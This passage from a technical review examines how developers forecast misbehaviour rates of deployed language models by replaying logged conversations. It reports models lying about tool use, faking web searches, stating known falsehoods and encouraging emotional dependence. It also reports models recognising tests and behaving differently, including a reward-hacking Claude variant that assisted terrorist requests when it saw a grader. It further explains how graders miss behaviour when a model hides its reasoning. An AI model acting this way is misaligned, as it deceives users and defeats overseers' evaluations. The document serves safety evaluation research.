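For a rare misbehaviour with true rate $q$, a forecast of $p$ has a loss about $q\log(q/p)-q+p$ higher than a perfect forecast. Forecasting half the true rate adds about $0.19\,q$ to the loss. The same twofold error adds 100 times as much for a misbehaviour 100 times as common, so a few common categories account for most of the total.

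The table shows the categories that mattered most, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column is replay's loss minus the no-change guess's loss, summed over 100,000 replies, so a positive number means replay did worse.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | Replay forecast | GPT-5.4 rate | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what the model's reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
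| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Other fifteen categories | – | – | – | +1.9 |

Replay had a lower loss than the no-change guess in 11 of the 20 categories but a higher loss in total. It forecast almost exactly the tripling of lies about tools, which the no-change guess missed. But it also forecast that fabricated facts would become half as common, and they became slightly more common. These two results nearly cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference in total loss. The preregistered test, which compares the average difference with what randomly assigning the signs of the differences would produce, gave $p=0.66$.

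A clerical mistake shows how much the average result can depend on one category. The registered analysis listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Replay came out ahead on average with the wrong number, though not significantly ($p=0.20$), and behind once the team corrected it.

Williams and colleagues note that replay had a smaller error than the no-change guess in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split favors replay because the no-change guess is, by definition, wrong by at least that factor in those 11 categories. Developers also can't know before release which categories will change that much. In the stable categories, replay forecast changes that didn't happen, which the team attributes to a fixed bias in the simulation.

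Replay beat the rates the team derived from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories ($p=0.047$). The team had to correct an error in those rates after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat this result as confirmatory.

A fixed bias does less damage to forecasts of direction, because those compare two simulations, one for each model. The same comparison could improve forecasts of the rate. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, both far below the live rates. Multiplying GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0 by the ratio of the simulated rates gives 54, much closer than 36.5 to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 63.4. Across the nine content categories with published figures, this rescaling reduces replay's median error from a factor of 1.49 to 1.25, compared with 1.38 for assuming no change. Because there are only nine categories and their outcomes were already known,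 a better test would be to register rescaled forecasts before the next release.

### Separating the sources of error

Once the new model is live, the developer can also replay it on prefixes from its own traffic. That extra rate, $r_c(X\to X)$, splits the error into two factors:

$$\frac{r_c(X\to Y)}{r_c(X)}=\underbrace{\frac{r_c(X\to Y)}{r_c(X\to X)}}_{\text{prefixes}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r_c(X\to X)}{r_c(X)}}_{\text{environment}}.$$

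The prefix factor compares the same model in the same simulation on old and new conversations. The environment factor compares simulation with real use on the new model's own traffic, which captures differences in the software that runs the model or in how its tools respond. The factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

Williams and colleagues expected the change in conversations to matter more than it did. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, since a developer can fix software more easily than predict what users will ask. But the evidence comes from closely related models, and from prefixes that spanned a long window even though rates vary from week to week.

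The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. A developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have expected the behavior to almost disappear, but it tripled. If the prefixes account for a factor of at most 2.5, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was sampling from the model through different software from the live product's, and have since changed this. They accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

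Replay did better at discovering calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. This retrospective check covered only one fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how often the audit would miss something. For GPT-5.4, the audit of live conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team's statistical claim that none occurred in more than about 3 per 100,000 replies assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times in the sample.

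Before a release, a developer can look for environment errors by replaying the current model on its own traffic and comparing the result with the live rates. A large gap in a category would be a good reason to distrust that category's forecast. The check can miss some errors, because a new model may use its tools differently and run into problems that the old one did not.

The split leaves out grader mistakes because the same graders score both sides of the comparison. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags another 10. The forecast and the measured live rate would agree at about 15, three times the true rate. Graders for misalignment also read the model's written reasoning. If later models stop writing down their intentions, the forecast and the measured live rate could both fall while the misbehaviour continues.

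### Whether a model can recognise the replay

Replay assumes that $P_X(c\mid h)$ is the same as in real use. This assumption fails if the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

Models have been able to recognize tests for some time. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the models overestimated how many transcripts came from tests.

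Williams and colleagues compared real use, replay and traditional tests for GPT-5.2. For one measure, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript. For the others, they searched the model's reasoning, either for statements that it was in an alignment test or for any thinking about graders and oversight, which they call metagaming.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
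| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | within 2.6 times of real use | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within 2.6 times of real use | 0.84–76.0% |

Traditional tests were detected almost perfectly, partly because some are obviously tests, such as competition mathematics questions and coding tasks that require a file called solution.py. Many of OpenAI's other tests, including Challenging Prompts, use real prompts and don't have this problem. Test recognition therefore probably has little to do with why replay outperforms Challenging Prompts.

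The low replay numbers come from an easy case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model, and the new model might detect the change of style. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring, because when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in live use.

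If models always behaved better when they recognised a test, a developer could treat test results as a lower bound on misbehaviour. Some evidence fits this pattern. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

But models can also do worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined whether six OpenAI models respect warnings while working on code. All six did worse in the test than in roughly comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of cases in the test, compared with 4.6–23.5% in real use.

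Hsu and Arnesen think the important factor is what the model believes the test measures. When the model correctly identified the goal in its reasoning as respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it identified the goal as resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. This comparison is itself observational, so the two groups of attempts may differ in other ways, for example if some warnings looked more suspicious than others.

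Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme case from Anthropic. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that reward cheating. The model still refused to help ordinary users with terrorist plots, but the researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. A developer who tested such a model in an obvious test environment would overestimate the harm it does in ordinary use.

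Because the sign of the bias is unknown, no standard correction will fix a test the model can recognise, so it is better to use inputs the model can't tell from real ones. This is the best argument for replay, but the evidence for it comes from GPT-5.2, and later models recognise tests more often. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its September 2026 predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The true rates may be higher than measured. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

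### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replay is harder for agents because a coding agent may call its tools hundreds of times after a single request, and each result depends on files, networks and services that have changed since. Recreating all of this exactly is often infeasible. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would be dangerous, because it could leak data or delete files during a test meant to estimate how often it does so.

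Williams and colleagues have another language model write the tools' answers instead. They tried this on about 120,000 pieces of work that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and they gave the simulator four aids:

- the original record, so that it can return the same result to an identical call;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
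- read-only access to network services.

In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 received a real continuation and a simulated one in random order and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid also helped on its own.

The team had tuned the simulator's and the discriminator's prompts in turn over eight rounds, so the result shows only that this particular discriminator performed at chance. A stronger model might do better. The original record is also least useful when the new model approaches the task differently, and its behaviour may well change most in those cases.

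Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own recorded work with simulated tools, the rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. The same simulation forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. GPT-5.4's replay of its own work tests the simulated environment but not this forecast, which has to be compared with GPT-5.5's own record after its internal release.

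Simulated tools can also bring back the problem of models recognising tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that an environment is artificial even when the task comes from real use. A reply in a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues lists tool errors and unexpectedly edited files among the things that prompt models to mention being tested, in real use as well as in simulation. A simulator needs to reproduce the failures that happen in real use without adding others. Unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour, so leaving them out would make the forecast too low.

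OpenAI now uses this kind of forecast in its release reports. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on replaying internal Codex traffic. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

That could be a real improvement. But the newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of the model were not substantial evidence about its alignment. Apollo's tests were not replays, so this criticism may not apply to replays. It would apply if GPT-6 Astra could recognise that the tools were simulated, and a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 can't establish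 whether it could.

### One reply at a time

Replay generates only the next reply, and the old model wrote the earlier replies in each prefix. After release, conversations will contain the new model's earlier replies, and users will react to them.

Suppose the old model never flatters, while the new one flatters in 2% of replies when the previous reply did not and in 10% when it did. Replay would forecast 2%, because the recorded replies contain no flattery. In a long conversation with the new model, the rate $p$ would settle where $p=0.02(1-p)+0.10\,p$, which gives 2.2%, close to the forecast. If the 10% were instead 60%, the rate would settle at 4.8%, more than twice the forecast. Replaying single replies is therefore adequate for a rare behaviour unless one instance makes the next far more likely.

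This may be why Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments. Their split of the error also gives an indirect check. GPT-5.4's earlier replies had shaped conversations in its own traffic, so the prefix factor includes any such feedback. That factor never exceeded about 2.5.

A factor of 2.5 could still matter for behaviours that build up slowly. One tracked category is encouraging users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Replay predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, slightly fewer than GPT-5.2's 12.6, but the live rate was 32.1. Feedback over many turns could explain much of that gap, but so could the simulated environment. Replaying whole conversations with simulated users would help to distinguish the two, though the simulated users could introduce errors of their own.

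## When inputs and systems change over time

A forecast based on last month's conversations holds next month only if little changes in between. Three things commonly change. The mix of inputs shifts, for example when the school term starts and more users want help with homework. The developer updates the model or its system prompt. Users also adapt to the model, so if long, detailed prompts get better answers, people start writing more of them.

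| Change | Estimates it spoils | Estimates that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | Any average over prompts, including replayed rates and average effects from logs | Estimates for one kind of prompt |
| Model or system prompt | Covariances, regressions and lagged correlations measured on the old system | Replay, because it runs the new system |
| Users' adaptation | Replay, because users wrote the recorded prompts for the old model | Covariances within fixed prompts |

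### A shift in the mean that looks like memory

Lagged correlations are especially sensitive to a shift. For example, each value in a process with no memory might be the mean plus independent noise with variance 1. The mean is +1 in the first half of a long record and −1 in the second, perhaps because the developer changed the system prompt halfway through. A push at one step doesn't affect later steps, so the true response is 1 at lag zero and 0 at every later lag.

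An analyst who assumes stationarity subtracts the overall mean, which is 0. The variance around it is 2, of which the noise contributes 1 and the shift contributes 1. Two values a few steps apart almost always come from the same half, so the product of their means is 1, and the noise averages out. Therefore

$$\frac{C(k)}{C(0)}\approx\frac{1}{1+1}=0.5$$

at every short lag. In a record of 1,000 steps, it is still 0.49 at lag ten. The formula forecasts that half of any push will persist. If someone adds 0.1 at each of eleven successive steps, it forecasts a final rise of $0.1\times(1+10\times0.5)=0.6$, when the true rise is 0.1.

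The general formula, which does not assume a Gaussian density, is hardly better. It gives about 0.45 even with the exact density of the whole record, which has one bell curve around +1 and another around −1.

The flat correlations suggest that the system does not lose half of a push at each step. If it did, the correlation would fall to 0.25 at lag two. But a real state that changes slowly, recorded with a lot of noise, would also give a flat curve, and a push on that state would last. The analyst has to know what happened halfway through to choose between the two explanations.

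### How much do users' prompts change?

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied shifts in WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They grouped about 479,000 English prompts by time, place and type of user, defined by when a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day. In each of 192 settings, they tuned one copy of a small open model on prompts from one source and a second copy, the oracle, on prompts that included some from the target source. GPT-4o then judged both copies' answers to new prompts from the target.

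The study covers 81 tuned models, 57,600 evaluation prompts and 4.68 million training prompts, with each training prompt counted once for every setting that uses it. The table shows how often the first copy beat or lost to the oracle. The similarity score is near 1 for two random samples of WildChat (0.96) and near 0 for very different sets of prompts.

| Difference between training and target | Similarity | Lost | Won |
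|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The average loss rate was 73%. A slightly worse answer counts as a full loss, so this rate doesn't show how much worse the answers became. The gap over time, which matters most to a developer with an old log, was modest but grew with the delay.

The similarity score is a poor predictor of the losses. Prompts from different types of user resembled each other more than prompts from different periods did, yet the losses across user types were twice as large. The design may explain some of this difference, because both copies trained partly on the same months in the comparisons over time, but on prompts from separate groups in the comparisons across user types. Heavy users also sent many variants of the same template, so an oracle may have been trained on near copies of its test prompts.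 Splitting the data so that no user appears in both training and test would show how much this overlap affects the results.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared how much misbehaviour rates varied within each model's deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Above the 75th percentile, it varied more between deployments, so the largest changes came with new models. For a typical category, a developer who compares live rates before and after a release could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new model.

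Some of the variation within a deployment comes from sources other than users. Williams and colleagues point out that system prompts and other settings also changed while each model was in use, which confounds the comparison. Weekly counts also vary by chance. Their GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations from seven and a half weeks, so a misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week, and that count can change to one or six without any change in the underlying rate. The team left out weeks with unusually small samples, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

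### A long window or a recent one

Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from a long window to cover more situations and even out seasonal patterns, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been a better choice. When they replayed WildChat conversations instead, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat is older, but it also has different users, so age is only one possible reason for the larger error.

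A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the rate of a misbehaviour drifts steadily by a fraction $\delta$ of itself per week, and the developer's sample contains $c$ cases per week. An average over $w$ weeks rests on about $cw$ cases, which gives a relative variance of $1/(cw)$. The average also lags behind the current rate by half the window, a relative error of $\delta w/2$. The expected squared error is therefore

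$$\frac{1}{cw}+\frac{\delta^2w^2}{4},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad w=\left(\frac{2}{c\,\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With a drift of 5% a week, the best window of past data is about six weeks if there are three cases a week, and less than two and a half weeks if there are 60. A developer who tracks several kinds of misbehaviour should therefore use longer windows for the rarer ones. Forecasting further ahead favours shorter windows, because the gap between the data and the forecast date is longer. Seasonal patterns are an exception, since data from last year's exam period may predict this year's better than last month's data would.

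A window should probably also cover whole weeks. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no overall trend in its scores, but they did find fluctuations that they attribute to daily and weekly cycles. They estimate that these cycles account for 20% of the variance and a swing of 14 points on a 100-point scale, and suggest that they occur because providers save computation when servers are busy.

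The evidence for the rhythms is weaker than the evidence against a trend. Six frequencies passed the 95% significance threshold, and none corresponds to exactly 24 hours. The spacing of the peaks implies that the analysis covered about 87 frequencies. If the threshold applies to each frequency separately, about four would pass by chance.

### Has the model itself changed?

Asking the same questions every day separates changes in the model from changes in users, because the inputs stay fixed. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 100 everyday tasks, such as identifying a bird or reading a graph, for under $50 a day across all the models it follows. As an example of how large the changes can be, it cites an earlier study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June.

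Their own evidence is less clear. In a trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly between 26 and 27 July 2026, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. One small drop is weak evidence. In two weeks of results from August, models often swapped places in the ranking, but none steadily rose or fell. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that changes to the models may explain these swings, but random sampling of replies could also produce them. If a third of 100 questions could go either way, the score would typically change by about 4 points from one day to the next even if the model stayed the same. Asking each question several times a day would help distinguish model changes from random variation.

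### When users adapt to a new model

A replay gives the new model prompts that users wrote for the old one, so it misses how users adapt their prompts to the new model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured this adaptation in an experiment. It randomly assigned 1,893 people to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 first rewrote the prompt. Each person had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image.

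The people with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target. To find out why, the researchers also ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. If $Q$ is the similarity to the target, the total gain splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{Q(\text{new model, old prompts})-Q(\text{old model, old prompts})}_{\text{what a replay measures}}+\underbrace{Q(\text{new model, new prompts})-Q(\text{new model, old prompts})}_{\text{users' adaptation}}.$$

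Replaying old prompts on the new model would have predicted the right direction but only 51% of the improvement, because the other 49% came from users adapting their prompts. More recent prompts from users of the old model would not have helped, since nobody had yet adapted to the new one. Simulating the adaptation with a language model could also mislead, as GPT-4's rewriting of prompts cancelled 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3.

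The experiment encouraged people to adapt, because they worked on one image repeatedly and could earn a bonus. Chatbot users may adapt less, or more slowly. In OpenAI's replays, using old conversations caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5, but Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's live rates between one and three weeks after its release, so that comparison would not show adaptation that takes months.

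### Forecasts that change their own data

When developers act on an estimate, they change the data used for the next one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named this problem and gave the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the customer more interest, and so makes default more likely. Safety forecasts more often make the predicted outcome less likely, because developers try to prevent it.

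Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 12 of every 10,000 replies when nobody intervenes. The developer adds safeguards in proportion to the latest forecast, preventing half a case for each case forecast, so a forecast of $f$ leads to a rate of $12-0.5f$. A first forecast of 12 lowers the rate to 6. If the developer then takes 6 as the new forecast and relaxes the safeguards, the rate rises to 9. The next values are 7.5 and 8.25, and the process settles at 8, where acting on the forecast produces the rate it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is well behaved. In this example, the process converges if the safeguards prevent less than one case for each case forecast.

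*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to calculate the strength of the feedback from a few rounds. The forecasts 12, 6 and 9 changed by −6 and then by +3. The ratio of these changes is −0.5, which means that each additional forecast case lowers the next rate by 0.5. From this the developer can calculate the stable value of 8 without waiting. But the method fails if the environment also drifts. If the rate without safeguards had risen from 12 to 15 before the last measurement, the third value would have been 12 instead of 9. The ratio would then be −1, and the developer would wrongly expect the forecasts to alternate between 12 and 6 forever.

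Ordinary logs can sometimes reveal the feedback too. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that this generally requires a record of each prediction. The record is not enough if the prediction follows exactly from the recorded features, because conversations with the same features then always receive the same prediction. Some randomness in the predictions solves this problem. Predictions with only a few possible values, such as "safe" and "unsafe", can also solve it if the outcome otherwise varies smoothly with the features.

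There is little evidence of such feedback from deployed language models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that chatbots learn beliefs from users and repeat them back with added authority, so that opinions converge. It tests this by measuring the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in WildChat users' messages. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a GPT model.

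Their method assumes that other influences change smoothly at those dates, but a new version may also attract different users or prompt people to try different tasks. Over the whole period, diversity fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six estimates were negative but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The results suggest that users' messages change when the model does, which matters for replay. The results do not show that training on users' messages caused the change.

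A model's outputs can also become its training data. Hardt proves that a steady supply of fresh data prevents runaway drift in an idealised setting with unlimited data and perfect training. If 10% of each round's data is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the fresh data shrinks by a tenth per round, to about 35% of its original size after ten rounds. The proof requires fresh data that the model has not influenced. Even text that people write themselves does not meet this condition if their opinions move towards a chatbot's answers.

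### Remedies and their limits

The easiest precaution is to log every change to the model, system prompt, tools and safeguards, and to analyse the periods between changes separately. In the example with the shifting mean, analysing each half alone gives the correct response of zero. Outsiders can do this only for changes they know about. Even with a log, analysts cannot separate the effects of changes made at the same time. For example, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and limited the length of its replies on the same day.

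A developer can look for unlogged changes by repeating the estimate in several time windows and checking whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. This works well for common behaviours, but for a behaviour with only three cases a week, it can reveal only a very large change. The check also cannot detect a change that happens after the record ends.

Analysts often remove slow trends by subtracting a local average, but this can also remove some of the system's real dependence on its past states. In the system $x(t+1)=0.8\,x(t)+\text{noise}$, subtracting the average of every block of ten steps lowers the estimated response at lag one from 0.8 to about 0.5. The blocks need to be much longer than the response, so the method cannot separate a drift from a response that lasts as long as the drift does.

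If only the mix of inputs has shifted, the developer can reweight old cases by

$$\frac{P_{\text{now}}(z)}{P_{\text{then}}(z)},$$

where $z$ is the kind of prompt. In the earlier example of a model that solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, suppose the share of easy tasks falls from 55% to 30%. Reweighting correctly lowers the forecast success rate from 72% to 62%. The forecast will be wrong if an update has changed how well the model handles hard tasks, or if today's hard tasks are harder than the old ones with the same label.

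Repeating the estimate over time helps with all three changes. Wang and colleagues recommend this for reward forecasts that hold for only about 30 training steps. Each new estimate takes more work and arrives after part of the change has happened. If the developer has acted on earlier estimates, the new one also describes a system that those actions have altered. Switching a safeguard off in a small random share of conversations would show what happens without it, but for a behaviour like dangerous medical advice, this would put some users at risk.

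## When the record does not cover the case of interest

Even if nothing changes over time, a log may contain few or no cases of the kind a developer wants to forecast. Most methods will still produce an estimate, but it will depend largely on assumptions.

### Features that always occur together

Suppose a chatbot app turns on web search whenever a user attaches a document, and never otherwise. Replies contain errors 5% of the time without either feature and 11% of the time with both. Write the rise in the error rate as $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if there is a document and $x_2$ is 1 if search is on. However many records of this kind the log contains, it determines only the sum, $b_1+b_2=6$ percentage points. If documents cause the whole rise, switching search off for documents would leave their error rate at 11%. If search causes the whole rise, the rate would fall to 5%. If documents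 add 10 points and search removes 4, it would rise to 15%.

If $d\cdot(x-\langle x\rangle)=0$ for every record, the inputs never vary in the direction $d$. The coefficients $b$ and $b+cd$ then fit the data equally well for any number $c$, so the data contain no information about the response in that direction. Here $d=(1,-1)$. The covariance matrix $C(0)$ has no inverse, but common remedies, such as using a pseudo-inverse or adding a small constant to the diagonal, still produce an estimate. Both would split the rise about evenly, 3 points each, but nothing in the data supports that split. The log can still be used to estimate what happens if documents and search keep arriving together.

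When two features almost always occur together, their effects can still be estimated separately, but a correlation of 0.99 multiplies the variance of each coefficient by $1/(1-0.99^2)\approx50$, and its standard error by about 7, relative to uncorrelated features.

Control engineers call the corresponding requirement persistent excitation: the inputs must vary in enough independent ways to reveal the system's whole response. For a linear system

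$$x(t+1)=A\,x(t)+B\,u(t)$$

with $n$ state variables and $m$ inputs, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, give the exact condition for noise-free data. The record determines $A$ and $B$ if and only if the recorded states and inputs, taken together, span $n+m$ independent directions. They also show that some questions need less. In one of their examples, a record of two steps leaves two of the system's six coefficients completely free, yet every system that fits the record is controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can steer it to any state.

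*Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) points out that an engineer who has recorded the full state can check the condition directly. Without that record, the engineer can guarantee the condition by applying a sufficiently varied input, which means disturbing the system.

### Why good regulation hides a response

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by heating more when it is cold outside. The heating strongly affects the room's temperature, but a record would show almost no correlation between the two, because the temperature barely changes. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) simulates a simple controller of this kind. The controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it directly controlled and −0.999 with the outside disturbance, which it did not affect.

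A chatbot's safeguards can work the same way. Suppose a developer tightens a filter whenever dangerous requests increase, and this keeps the rate of harmful replies constant. The log would then show no relation between the filter's strictness and harm, and an analyst might conclude that the filter does nothing. The analyst can reasonably use the log to predict what happens while the developer keeps adjusting the filter, but not what would happen if the adjustments stopped.

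Recording the dangerous requests helps in principle, because the analyst can then compare periods with equal numbers of requests but different filter settings. Such periods are rare when the filter is well regulated, because its setting closely follows the number of requests. If the correlation between requests and filter settings is −0.999, the standard errors are about 22 times what they would be if the two varied independently. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), a study of electrical power systems, notes that identification is impossible when the feedback is constant and there is no external disturbance. Small random changes to the filter would provide such a disturbance, at some risk to users.

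### Weighting old records to match a new mix

If the log contains some relevant cases, but too few, the developer can count them more heavily, using the same ratio that corrects for a shifted mix of inputs, $w=P_{\text{new}}(z)/P_{\text{old}}(z)$. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Large weights make the estimate depend on few records, which the effective sample size measures:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

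This equals the number of records if all weights are equal, and approaches 1 if a single record has nearly all the weight.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 logged conversations, of which 20 are agentic tasks with many tool calls. The developer plans a coding product in which 60% of the work will be agentic.

| Kind | Records | Old share | New share | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
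| Agentic | 20 | 0.2% | 60% | 300 | 6,000 |
| Ordinary | 9,980 | 99.8% | 40% | 0.40 | 4,000 |

The effective sample size is about 56. If the failure rate is about 10% for both kinds, the standard error is 4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for 10,000 equally weighted records.

The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high. A log of 300 conversations from the same traffic has a 55% chance of containing no agentic tasks. If it contains none, all its records have equal weight and the effective sample size is 300, even though the log contains nothing about most of the planned use. An average weight far from 1 is a warning sign, and here the average would be 0.4. But this check requires the developer to know that agentic tasks exist and how common they are in each mix.

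### Failures too rare to appear

If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$, which falls to about 5% when $np=3$. So if a million conversations contain no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 per million. A deployment of a billion conversations could still contain about 3,000 failures.

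Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. It has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion. An upper bound on the failure rate, estimated from a replay with no detected failures, also assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader recognises only half of them, the bound from one million conversations doubles from 3 to 6 per million.

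Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous kinds of conversation more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose the once-in-10-million failure occurs only in questions about chemistry, which make up one conversation in 1,000. It then occurs in 1 in 10,000 chemistry questions, so a replay of a million of them would produce about 100 failures. Multiplying the failure rate in the replay by chemistry's share of traffic gives the overall rate. The extra sampling doesn't help detect failures on other topics, so the method depends on knowing in advance which kinds of conversation are dangerous.

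The same idea works for rare replies to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weighted each reply by its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the altered one. The altered model must be able to produce every harmful reply that the normal one can. These weights usually become extreme for long texts. One of the team's remedies is to generate only the first few tokens with the altered model and the rest with the normal model, so the ratio is exactly 1 for every later token.

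The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The small probabilities it measures can matter a lot. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

### Forecasting from near misses

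Prompts that produce no failures can still show how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this with a prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the probability that the model's reply to that prompt shows the behaviour. They forecast $Q(n)$, the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among $n$ prompts.

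The forecast uses extreme value theory, which describes the highest values in large samples. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, and assume that the fraction $S$ of prompts above a high score follows

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b,$$

with $a$ negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to $S=1/n$. It follows that $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks as a power of $n$. The table shows an invented case in which it halves with every tenfold increase in prompts.

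| Number of prompts $n$ | $-\log Q(n)$ | Worst elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.0000002% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% | Forecast |

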